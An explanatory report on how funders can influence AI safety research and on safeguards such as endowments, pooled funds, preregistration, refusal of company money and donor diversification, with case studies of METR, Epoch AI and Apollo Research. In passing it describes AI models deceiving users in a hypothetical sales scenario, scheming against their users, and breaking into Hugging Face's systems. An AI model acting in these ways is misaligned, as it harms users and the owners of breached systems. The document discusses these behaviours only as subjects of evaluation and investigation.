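# Institutional Safeguards for the Independence of AI Safety Research

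## How a funder can influence research

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Some of it concerns the models themselves, for instance tests of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and some concerns the laws and institutions around them. A large part of it is evaluation, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines as the empirical assessment of AI systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Universities, government institutes, non-profit groups and frontier AI companies all do such work. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models.

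The organisations that fund AI safety research often have a stake in its results. A company may lose sales or face new rules if a study finds that its model is dangerous. A foundation that has warned about a risk for years may not welcome evidence that the risk is small. Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of research that companies produce. The evidence of funder influence is firmer in older fields. In research on drugs, tobacco, nutrition and chemicals, studies with an industry sponsor more often favour the sponsor's product. According to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a paper on how to weigh evidence about health hazards, this difference remains after researchers control for other weaknesses in method. Checking a study's methods alone would therefore miss part of the sponsor's influence.

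### What independence means

A research group can be independent in its finances, its working decisions and its publications, and it can have one kind of independence without the others. It is financially independent if no single payer could badly damage it by leaving and its income does not depend on what it finds. It is independent in its working decisions if the researchers choose their questions, staff and methods, and interpret their data, without needing a funder's approval. It is independent in its publications if the researchers can make their findings public when they are ready, even if the funder objects.

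Writers on AI evaluation differ slightly on what independence requires. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, grades an assessment partly by how much control the developer keeps over the choice of systems, the questions an assessor may ask and the disclosure of findings. Adan and colleagues also hold that evaluators should judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure, but they add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests and to continue their work over time. These added conditions are useful because an evaluator who is free to publish anything may still rely on computing power that someone else can switch off.

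### Who pays

A funder here is anyone who gives a research group money or something the group would otherwise have to buy. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what the plan of a clinical trial should contain, likewise counts free drugs, equipment and statistical services as indirect funding. The equivalents in AI are free computing time and free use of a company's models.

Among funders, companies have the most obvious stake. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI on its *Support Us* page as a client for model evaluations in 2025. Foundations also fund research. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the processors that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used in a speech-recognition study, though the study tested capability more than safety. Governments mostly buy advice or assessments. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities,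 has a contract with the European AI Office to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR also appeals to individual donors on the fundraising site Every.org, where it describes its support as coming from "a wide range of independent donors".

Employees of AI companies are a separate case because they donate as private individuals but may hold shares in the firms under study. METR refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, and it has taken no money from the companies themselves. It does use what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models), so AI companies are among its funders by the broad definition.

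### One study in six stages

Suppose a small non-profit group wants to learn whether a new AI model deceives its users. The researchers write a thousand conversations in which a truthful answer would get in the way of the model's assigned task. In one, the model plays a sales assistant whose instructions mention a fault in the product, and a customer asks about faults. The researchers then count how often the model's answers contradict the facts in its instructions. In this example, the company that built the model funds the study, though a foundation or a ministry could influence it in many of the same ways for reasons of its own. Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that the history of food, drug and tobacco research shows that industry can influence a study at any stage.

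A funder can influence research before a study begins. A company might offer to fund a related question, such as how users can learn to spot a deceptive answer, instead of the one a group wants to study. Researchers call this agenda-setting. The most direct safeguard is an endowment, which is capital that a group invests so that the returns pay for work over many years. The group can spend those returns on a question that no donor likes.

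The company can also choose who does the work. Suppose two teams apply for funding. One tests models with single blunt questions and rarely finds deception, while the other uses long conversations and often finds it. The company can fund the first team, never interfere with its work, and still get a reassuring answer from honest researchers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Its example is cardiovascular research, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and the funding often made those scientists prominent. The paper also discusses a collaboration between Meta and academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. The academic leads already had ties to Meta and could recruit only people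 who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

Two safeguards keep funders from choosing the researchers. A pooled fund combines money from several funders and lets a separate body pick the recipients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one that frontier AI companies would pay into. A firewall keeps the people who raise or give money out of decisions about the work. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, calls for something similar, asking research institutions to put their commercial partnerships under arm's-length oversight.

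Then the researchers have to design the test, and small choices can determine the result. If the model gives a false answer in 30 of the thousand conversations, it passes with a limit of 5% and fails with a limit of 1%. Whether a misleading silence counts as deception may matter just as much. Drug companies have long used this kind of freedom. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* includes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most of the industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials could not show whether a competitor's drug worked better.

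Bak-Coleman and colleagues find a similar pattern in research on Meta's platforms, where the standard of evidence was looser for benefits than for harms. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1. The election collaboration, which looked for harms, applied a stricter correction because it tested many outcomes at once, which is good practice. One result was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The correction raised its p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers treated it as not significant, although 0.076 would have met the threshold used in the study of benefits.

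The main safeguard at this point is preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped record of their questions and analysis before they know the results. In a registered report, a journal also accepts the article based on its plan. Both practices fix the design but don't guarantee that it is fair, because a company can try several versions in private and register the one it prefers.

Our imagined researchers also need access to the model, which gives the company a power that most funders lack. It could supply a version with an extra filter that ordinary customers do not have, limit the number of conversations, or withhold the records that would explain an odd result. Something like the extra filter affected the 2020 election project, when Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Reviewers and editors did not know about these measures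 when the papers came out. Even a cooperative company may give less access than a study needs. In 2026 METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved.

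Control of access may affect independence more than control of design does. Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. They found that projects were at most partially independent when Africans led the design but did not control the computing power, funding and model access. They acknowledge that their definitions partly build in this link, and twelve cases is a small sample. The safeguard is an agreement, signed before the work starts, that specifies what the evaluators may see. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and explaining every refusal. Legislators can also write such terms into law.

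Once a study has results, its funder can try to change them or block their publication. In medicine, the contract may allow this. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* reports that sponsors often own the data and that academic authors' publication rights are often limited. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers from 208 published trials on diet, exercise, smoking, sexual health and drug use, and half replied. The survey asked about seven kinds of pressure, including requests to leave out findings, delays until a more favourable time such as the end of an election, and attempts to discredit the team. Eighteen percent of respondents reported at least one kind. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it thought unfavourable.

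Most of these reports concerned government funders, and none came from a trial funded only by industry or philanthropy. The reports suggest that companies are not the only funders who interfere, but they are poor evidence that companies don't interfere, because the sample was small and could not include a trial that a funder had completely suppressed. The overall rate of such pressure is also very uncertain, ranging from 9% if none of the authors who did not respond had met it to 59% if all of them had.

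A contract can protect the deception study at this stage by guaranteeing the researchers' right to publish and denying the company the power to block results. The company may still get a redaction right, which lets it remove defined kinds of information, such as trade secrets, without blocking the report. Preregistration helps again, because readers can compare the published results with the plan and notice what is missing.

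Finally, a company that has respected every term of a grant can decline to renew it without giving a reason. All twelve of the African projects ran on time-limited resources. Gratitude is a softer influence. Heiss and Freiling point out that even small gifts can make researchers feel indebted and favour the giver without noticing. To reduce the fear of non-renewal, a group can refuse money from AI companies, spread its income over many donors, build an endowment or ask for irrevocable gifts, which the donor has no legal right to take back or redirect.

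| Stage | What the funder could do | Independence at stake | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Pay for a neighbouring topic | Working decisions | Endowments, pooled funds, independent boards |
| Choice of researcher | Pick a team whose methods tend to reassure | Working decisions | Pooled funds, firewalls |
| Design | Press for a narrow definition or a lenient limit | Working decisions | Preregistration, registered reports, firewalls |
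| Access to the model | Supply a special version, limit use, withhold records | Working decisions | Agreements with evaluators, legal requirements |
| Analysis and publication | Delay, reword or veto the findings | Publication | Publication rights, narrow redaction rights, preregistration |
| Renewal of the grant | Leave, or let the group fear it | Money | Refusing company money, many donors, endowments, irrevocable gifts |

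### The expected cost of an unwelcome finding

The researchers know from the first day that the grant will end, so the fear of losing it can affect every earlier stage. They may drop a question or soften a sentence because the funder might object, without anyone having asked them to. This is anticipatory self-censorship, and it leaves no trace in a contract or an email. A simple product gives a rough measure of the pressure behind it:

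*expected cost = perceived chance that the funder leaves × the funder's share of the budget*

Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a funder will leave if they report that the model deceives its users. For a group that spends $2 million a year, the expected loss from reporting is $140,000 (7% of its budget) if that funder supplies 70% of its funding, and $20,000 (1%) if the funder supplies 10%. Expected loss probably understates the difference, because a group can survive losing a tenth of its income but may well close after losing 70%.

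Several safeguards reduce the chance that a group will lose funding over an unwelcome finding. An irrevocable gift removes that risk for money the group already holds, and a grant of several years delays it. In a pooled fund, a funder who dislikes a finding cannot drop the group that made it, as long as a separate body really does choose the recipients. A firewall helps if it keeps donors' reactions away from the people who write the findings. A contract can guarantee researchers the same fee whatever they find, which removes the most direct penalty but leaves the company free to hire someone else next time.

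Other safeguards reduce the share of the budget that any one donor supplies. Spreading income over many donors does this, and so do the returns on an endowment. Refusing money from AI companies cuts their share to zero but raises everyone else's. If a group gets 50% of its budget from one foundation and 30% from a company, and it gives up the company's money without replacing it, the foundation then supplies 71% of the remaining budget. At the same 10% chance that the foundation leaves, the expected loss rises from 5% of the budget to about 7%. Spreading income also does little to reduce the expected loss if the donors think alike. Ten donors who each supply a tenth of the budget, and who would each be 10% likely to leave over the same finding, together put 10% of the budget at risk, as much as a single donor who supplied all of it.

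Preregistration makes it harder to hide a finding, and publication rights make it harder for a funder to block one. But a group with both protections can still lose its largest donor the year after it publishes.

The same calculation applies to support other than money. If 60% of a group's projects need early access to one company's unreleased models, and the researchers see a 10% chance that the company will withdraw that access over an unfavorable finding, publishing the finding carries an expected loss of 6% of their projects, even if the company has never paid them anything.

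## Refusing money from AI companies

The simplest response to a funder with a stake in the results is to refuse its money. A group that does this needs a rule specifying which funders and kinds of support are covered, because an AI company can help a research group without giving it money. For example, METR takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI lets it use models for free.

### What the rule can cover

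Payment for evaluations creates the clearest conflict of interest, because the company under test pays for the report and then decides whether to hire the same evaluator again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Grants create a less direct conflict, since they usually fund general work rather than a single report. But a group that bans only fees could refuse $200,000 from a company for an evaluation and accept the same sum from it as a grant.

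Apollo Research is an outside evaluator that studies scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against the people who use it. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo charges companies for evaluations but takes no other grants or investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Free use of models is harder to refuse than money. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model can only get it from the developer. But METR also uses companies' free tokens for its own research and engineering, and it could buy many of those. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, listed free access among the group's "conflicting incentives" in a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, and said that several companies provided it even when METR was not evaluating their models. Other donors can cover at least part of this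 cost. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of the group's donors and clients, includes a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation.

Donations from company staff are private gifts, but the donors may own shares in the company and may care what their colleagues think of the results. In the same appeal, Barnes said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Under that limit, employees could have given up to about $6.8 million of METR's 2024 income. METR has since replaced the limit with its ban on gifts that employees make or direct.

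The new rule still has some gaps. It doesn't mention former employees. METR also accepts money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which collect donations and choose where to send them. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its managers then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift to METR. Small gifts are also hard to check because Every.org, the site METR recommends for most ways of giving, passes donations on in batches, so the rule may depend on donors' honesty.

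A group or its staff can also own shares in AI companies. A researcher who used to work at Google may still own Google shares, and a rule against company donations doesn't cover those. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Epoch AI invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to rise in exactly the situations where its work matters most.

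Finally, evaluators can get money from investors, either as donations from a foundation that owns part of an AI company they test or by selling shares in themselves. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Apollo said in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo's ban on investment from companies it evaluates matters more now, because a for-profit company can sell shares and a charity can't. The ban does not mention investors who also own shares in those companies.

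### How three groups set their rules

| | METR | Epoch AI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | Refuses it | Accepts it, at consultants' prices or above | Asks for fair market pay that does not depend on the result |
| Other money from AI companies | Has taken none | Accepts it for projects, and says it discloses sponsorship | Refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates |
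| Free use of models | Accepts it for evaluations, research and engineering | No specific rule on its funders page, but says it discloses data access agreements | No specific rule in its published norms |
| Donations from company staff | Refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies | No specific rule on its funders page | No specific rule in its published norms |
| Shares in AI companies | General policy of reducing conflicts of interest and disclosing the rest | Invests part of its own funds in AI stocks | Staff with a financial interest sit out the evaluation |

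Apollo's policy comes from its view that evaluation should grow into an established industry like others, in which clients pay evaluators fairly for their work. It says that other mechanisms may be promising later. It refuses any work whose pay depends on the outcome, so a company can't offer a bonus for a reassuring report, but Apollo still has a reason to keep its clients happy.

Epoch AI takes most of its money from grants and donations, but it also lists eight engagements with four frontier AI companies since 2024. Three were with Google DeepMind, three with OpenAI, and one each with xAI and Anthropic. They range from a small pilot of a new benchmark (a standard set of test problems) to evaluations of the companies' own models. Epoch AI says it asks several questions before accepting a partner, including whether it will publish the work and whether it will have full editorial control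 over what it publishes. It allows exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients.

Epoch AI discloses the size of nearly all its listed donations but not of its contracts, so outsiders can't work out how much of its income comes from any one AI company. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in listed donations since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Losing this donor would probably hurt Epoch AI more than losing every AI company as a client.

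### What refusal costs

METR's main expense is staff, and it competes for them with the companies whose money it refuses. Barnes wrote that METR has to follow safety arguments that increasingly depend on the details of how companies train their models. It therefore needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies. She called team growth the central constraint on publishing more and better research, and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, especially given "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

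Donations provided 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page that republishes data from METR's tax filing. Contributions made up $13,603,035 of the $13,639,155 total, and the rest was investment income. METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. The highest salary that METR itself paid to anyone named in the filing was $243,560, though some of the others named also received pay from related organisations. METR ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending.

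That year METR also announced its first large institutional grant. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes funding from an initiative housed at TED for work on tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its own *Updates*. Its *Careers* page now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Base salary leaves out shares, which a non-profit can't offer and which can be worth far more than salary at a company whose value is rising quickly.

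The $71 million in commitments isn't directly comparable with the $13.6 million, because donors may pay it out over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) converted the $71 million into "annualized funding commitments of $142M", which assumes that donors will keep promising money at the same rate. Even so, the commitments are more than eight times METR's 2024 spending, so METR can afford to refuse company money for now.

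It is less clear that evaluators who refuse AI companies' money could fund all the evaluation that companies now want. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access to staff and systems as an employee. OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have this access at Anthropic. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so six-person teams at four companies would take up about half of them.

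Anthropic has filled part of the gap by bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. CNBC reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly "given the importance and urgency", though the company said that money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR and other non-profit groups plan to use their own money to pilot parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Their donors would then be subsidizing safety work at a company valued at $965 billion in a May funding round. Epoch AI tries to avoid this kind of subsidy by charging market prices.

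### The case for refusal

An AI company cannot pressure an evaluator by threatening to withhold fees if the evaluator takes none. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. METR received no payment for its part in the investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI could not threaten to withhold payment over the findings.

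Refusal is also easier for outsiders to check than most promises of independence. Epoch AI's promise of editorial control depends on contracts and conversations that the public may never see. In its tax filing for 2024, METR reported zero revenue from services. If METR filled in the form correctly, that figure would include any fee for an evaluation, but not gifts from company employees, which would be listed under contributions with everyone else's.

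There is little direct evidence of how much refusing company money improves research on AI. In medicine, industry-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor, which is a good reason to worry about payment. But this finding comes from comparing sponsored research with other research, and drug researchers without a sponsor can often study a drug that is already on the market. An AI evaluator who refuses a company's money may still need its permission to see an unreleased model. Refusal therefore probably removes less of the company's influence in AI than the medical evidence suggests.

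### The case against refusal

METR's experience is evidence against the objection that refusing money cuts researchers off from people who know how the models work. Its staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI without pay from either, and Anthropic has agreed to let them publish without its approval, subject to limited redactions. Companies have reasons to give METR this access, since governments and the press take its reports seriously. An unknown group might be able to get access only through a paid contract.

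The objection that refusal leads to less research is stronger. Barnes described this effect even at METR, which is unusually good at raising money. A group that can't get foundation funding may have to choose between company money and closing. A strict rule against company money would then end the research it was meant to keep independent. Apollo's rules may suit such a group better, if it has enough clients that it can afford to lose one.

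Critics have also argued that METR's refusal of company money makes it look more independent than it is. According to El Destape, an Argentine news site, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The site also reports that METR's members include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes herself worked at the last two. The site adds that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has made AI safety one of its main causes.

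Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the investor part of this criticism in more detail in a viral post, which Protos reported without verifying its claims. Bass's argument starts with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who owned a stake in Anthropic. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, that would be worth up to about $7.7 billion. Bass claims that this wealth helps fund Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which in turn support METR.

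Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. The last step in Bass's argument is also uncertain, because METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures among its supporters, though its list ends with "many others". Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI, which has also evaluated models, is much better documented.

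Moskovitz's reply also leaves open whether the foundation has a stake. If a damaging report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a foundation with 0.8% of the company would have about $770 million less to give away. Such a stake is a financial interest that METR's ban on company money does not cover. It doesn't show that anyone at the foundation would pressure an evaluator, and a foundation that cares about AI safety might welcome the report.

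A rule against money from any donor who owns shares in AI companies would be very hard to follow. Good Ventures' tax filing names hundreds of public stocks, and large foundations with diversified investments probably own shares in companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet. METR would have to refuse most of the foundations that could replace company money. A more practical rule might have METR refuse donors who hold more than a set percentage of their wealth in a company it evaluates, and disclose any smaller holdings in the evaluation. METR already promises that its assessments of companies will disclose conflicts it can't remove, but it could keep that promise for donors' shares only if the donors told it what they owned.

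The criticism of METR's staff is harder to answer with a rule. METR recruits people who have worked at AI companies, or could, because they understand how the companies build and test their models. Banning them would remove some personal ties, but it would also make the evaluators easier to mislead. Apollo keeps people who own shares in a company out of that company's evaluation. This deals with the financial part of the problem, but not with friendships with former colleagues or researchers' hopes of working at the company later.

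## Spreading funding across many donors

A group that refuses money from AI companies relies more on its other donors, and in AI safety most of that money comes through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, chooses grants mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Having many donors protects a group more if they contribute evenly and are unlikely to all leave at once.

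### How concentrated the funding is

The fullest public figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen organisations that fund AI safety, including Manifund's own grant platform. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of that, or 72%.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
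| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Many of these figures are Manifund's estimates. Some money appears twice because Coefficient Giving also supports organisations that make their own grants. Some figures also include unrelated causes. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI. The table leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

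Coefficient Giving's own count, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is somewhat lower, at $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. That would still be 69% of the total. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

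Other funders are growing too, so Coefficient Giving's share could fall to about 54% in 2026. Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without it, Coefficient Giving's expected share is 62%. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026, and a group that refuses money from AI companies would probably refuse the foundation's money as well.

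In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving calls for more donors, acknowledging that it and Good Ventures supply a large share of the field's money and that others could correct their blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving was slow to act when better AI models made technical safety research more useful, while a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of the work. The post also says that Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and that some conservative groups working on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures.

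Applicants can feel this concentration directly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, itbb's critical essay on the field's finances, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, who had asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and been turned down. He described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

### Measuring concentration

A simple way to measure concentration is to square each donor's share of the budget and add up the results. For a group that gets 70% of its money from one donor, 20% from a second and 10% from a third:

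*0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54*

Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and competition authorities use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If you picked a dollar from the research group's budget at random, the donor who gave it would, on average, have supplied 54% of the budget. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. For this group, which has three donors, that number is about 1.9.

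Manifund's figures for 2025 give the same result for the whole field, 0.54. The expected figures for 2026 give 0.33, equivalent to about three equal donors. Without the OpenAI Foundation, they give 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 equal donors.

The index depends on who counts as a separate donor. Suppose the 70% donor and the 20% donor both made their money from the same company. A fall in its share price could hurt both donors, and a damaging report about the company could annoy them. Counted as one donor, they supply 90% of the funding, and the index rises to 0.82, equivalent to about 1.2 equal donors.

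This could soon matter a great deal, because Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, and itbb reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. A group with twenty donors from Anthropic, each giving 5% of its budget, would have an index of 0.05 if it counted each person separately. It would be wiser to count them as one if it were writing a report about Anthropic.

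Some links between donors are easy to miss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which outside evaluators recommend recipients, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names only one funder for that year, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. A group that gets half its budget from this fund and half from Coefficient Giving seems to have two equal donors and an index of 0.50. But if all the money from Coefficient Giving came from Moskovitz, and the fund's two backers split each grant in the same proportions as the round, Moskovitz would supply 73% of the group's budget and the index would be 0.61.

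A list of donors can also hide how much each one gives. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a non-profit that researches AI safety, names five principal supporters and describes them as diverse. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), a copy of a grant record, puts Coefficient Giving's September 2025 grant to FAR.AI at $28.7 million over three years. If the announced total includes that whole grant, Coefficient Giving provided as much as 96% of the funding. Publishing each donor's share, or just the largest, would prevent this confusion.

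### The US public support test

American tax law tests whether a charity depends on too few donors. It treats a charity as a private foundation unless the charity shows otherwise, and private foundations face tighter rules, including a tax on their investment income. A charity funded by donations usually avoids this status by passing the public support test, which requires at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public.

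For this test, the Internal Revenue Service counts a donor's money as public support only up to 2% of everything the group received in those five years. It generally adds together gifts from a donor, close relatives and companies the donor controls. Anything above 2% still counts towards the total. Money from governments and other publicly supported charities counts in full as public support unless the original donor earmarked it for the group.

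If a group receives $8 million from one donor and $100,000 from each of twenty others over five years, its total is $10 million and the limit is $200,000. Only $200,000 of the large donor's money counts as public support, along with the full $2 million from the others. Public support is $2.2 million, or 22% of the total, so the group fails the test. It might still keep its status under a looser rule for groups above 10% if it can show that it actively seeks public support.

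With 37 small donors instead of twenty, the group would pass the test with just under 34% public support. But the large donor would still supply 68% of its money, giving a concentration index of 0.47, equivalent to about 2.1 equal donors. A group can therefore pass while depending heavily on one person. Under the exemption, if the $8 million came from a publicly supported charity, all of the group's income would count as public support even with only twenty small donors, though losing that charity would cut its budget by 80%.

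A group with well-spread funding can also fail the test. Ten private donors who each give a tenth of the budget produce an index of only 0.10, but the test counts 2% of the budget from each, so public support is 20%. Seventeen equal donors would be enough to pass. The test separates charities with broad public support from those that run on a few people's money, and it's a poor guide to whether a research group could survive losing its largest donor. But it does give a group a legal reason to look for more donors.

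### Capping the largest donor

A group can also limit how much of its funding comes from one donor. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped start what became Coefficient Giving, caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from one source.

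When a group caps one donor's share of its budget, money from other donors raises the amount it can accept from that donor. If a group lets Good Ventures pay for up to half its budget, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. With a 20% cap, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept only 25 cents. Coefficient Giving calls the 50% arrangement an implicit match, and it has also sometimes offered formal matches.

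If a group already gets 50% of its funding from Good Ventures and caps it at that share, losing $1 million from a smaller donor means also giving up $1 million from Good Ventures, unless the group replaces the lost money or relaxes its rule. The cap therefore reduces the large donor's influence but makes offending a smaller donor cost the group more.

Caps on a single donor's share of funding are hard to keep when grantees grow quickly. Coefficient Giving encourages strong grantees to plan larger budgets, including for computing and salaries, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. For that money to make up no more than half its budget, Redwood would need at least another $35 million a year from other donors, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees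 in 2025. A strict cap could protect Redwood's independence but prevent much of the research it was about to do.

### What the financial evidence measures

A 2019 meta-analysis by Hung and Hager, which combined the results of many earlier studies, found a small positive association between having several sources of income and financial health in non-profits. The usual explanation, borrowed from investing, is that total income is steadier when the sources don't all fail in the same year. But the finding is about non-profits in general, and the association may arise because better-run organisations attract more kinds of funding.

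Studies of funding diversification measure financial outcomes such as reserves and income growth. They are useful for judging whether a group will survive, but they are weak evidence that having more donors makes its findings more honest. A group can be financially stable because it never publishes anything its donors dislike. To show whether more donors lead to more candour, studies would have to compare what groups publish.

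According to itbb, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. It kept working by spending its reserves. The drop shows how much a few large grants can matter, but it may not mean that Redwood lost funding. American non-profits often record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it, so a year with almost no revenue may fall in the middle of a grant. An average over several years would better show how much Redwood depends on any donor.

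### The Good Ventures withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of areas and gave up its plans to enter new ones in the near term. The areas it dropped made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy told the affected grantees privately and apologised for not anticipating the change better.

One of the groups that lost out was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk and how to reason better. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists a two-year, $4.5 million grant recommendation from Open Philanthropy in September 2022, though the site marks this entry as having failed a source check. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Lightcone as saying that Good Ventures later stopped accepting recommendations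 to fund it. The change ruled out projects involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if that was a small part of their work. Another potential donor, the Future Fund, had closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, blamed Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. In the podcast interview *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that this concern grew around 2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the interview was one-sided.

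Lightcone did not lose its grants because of a research finding, so the case is weak evidence that donors punish unwelcome results. It is better evidence of how large the risk is, because a change that affected less than 5% of Good Ventures' giving removed a major source of Lightcone's money. The case also shows how a vague rule can make groups cautious. Lightcone found the boundary "somewhat confusing and unclear", and a group that can't tell where the boundary lies has a reason to stay well away from it.

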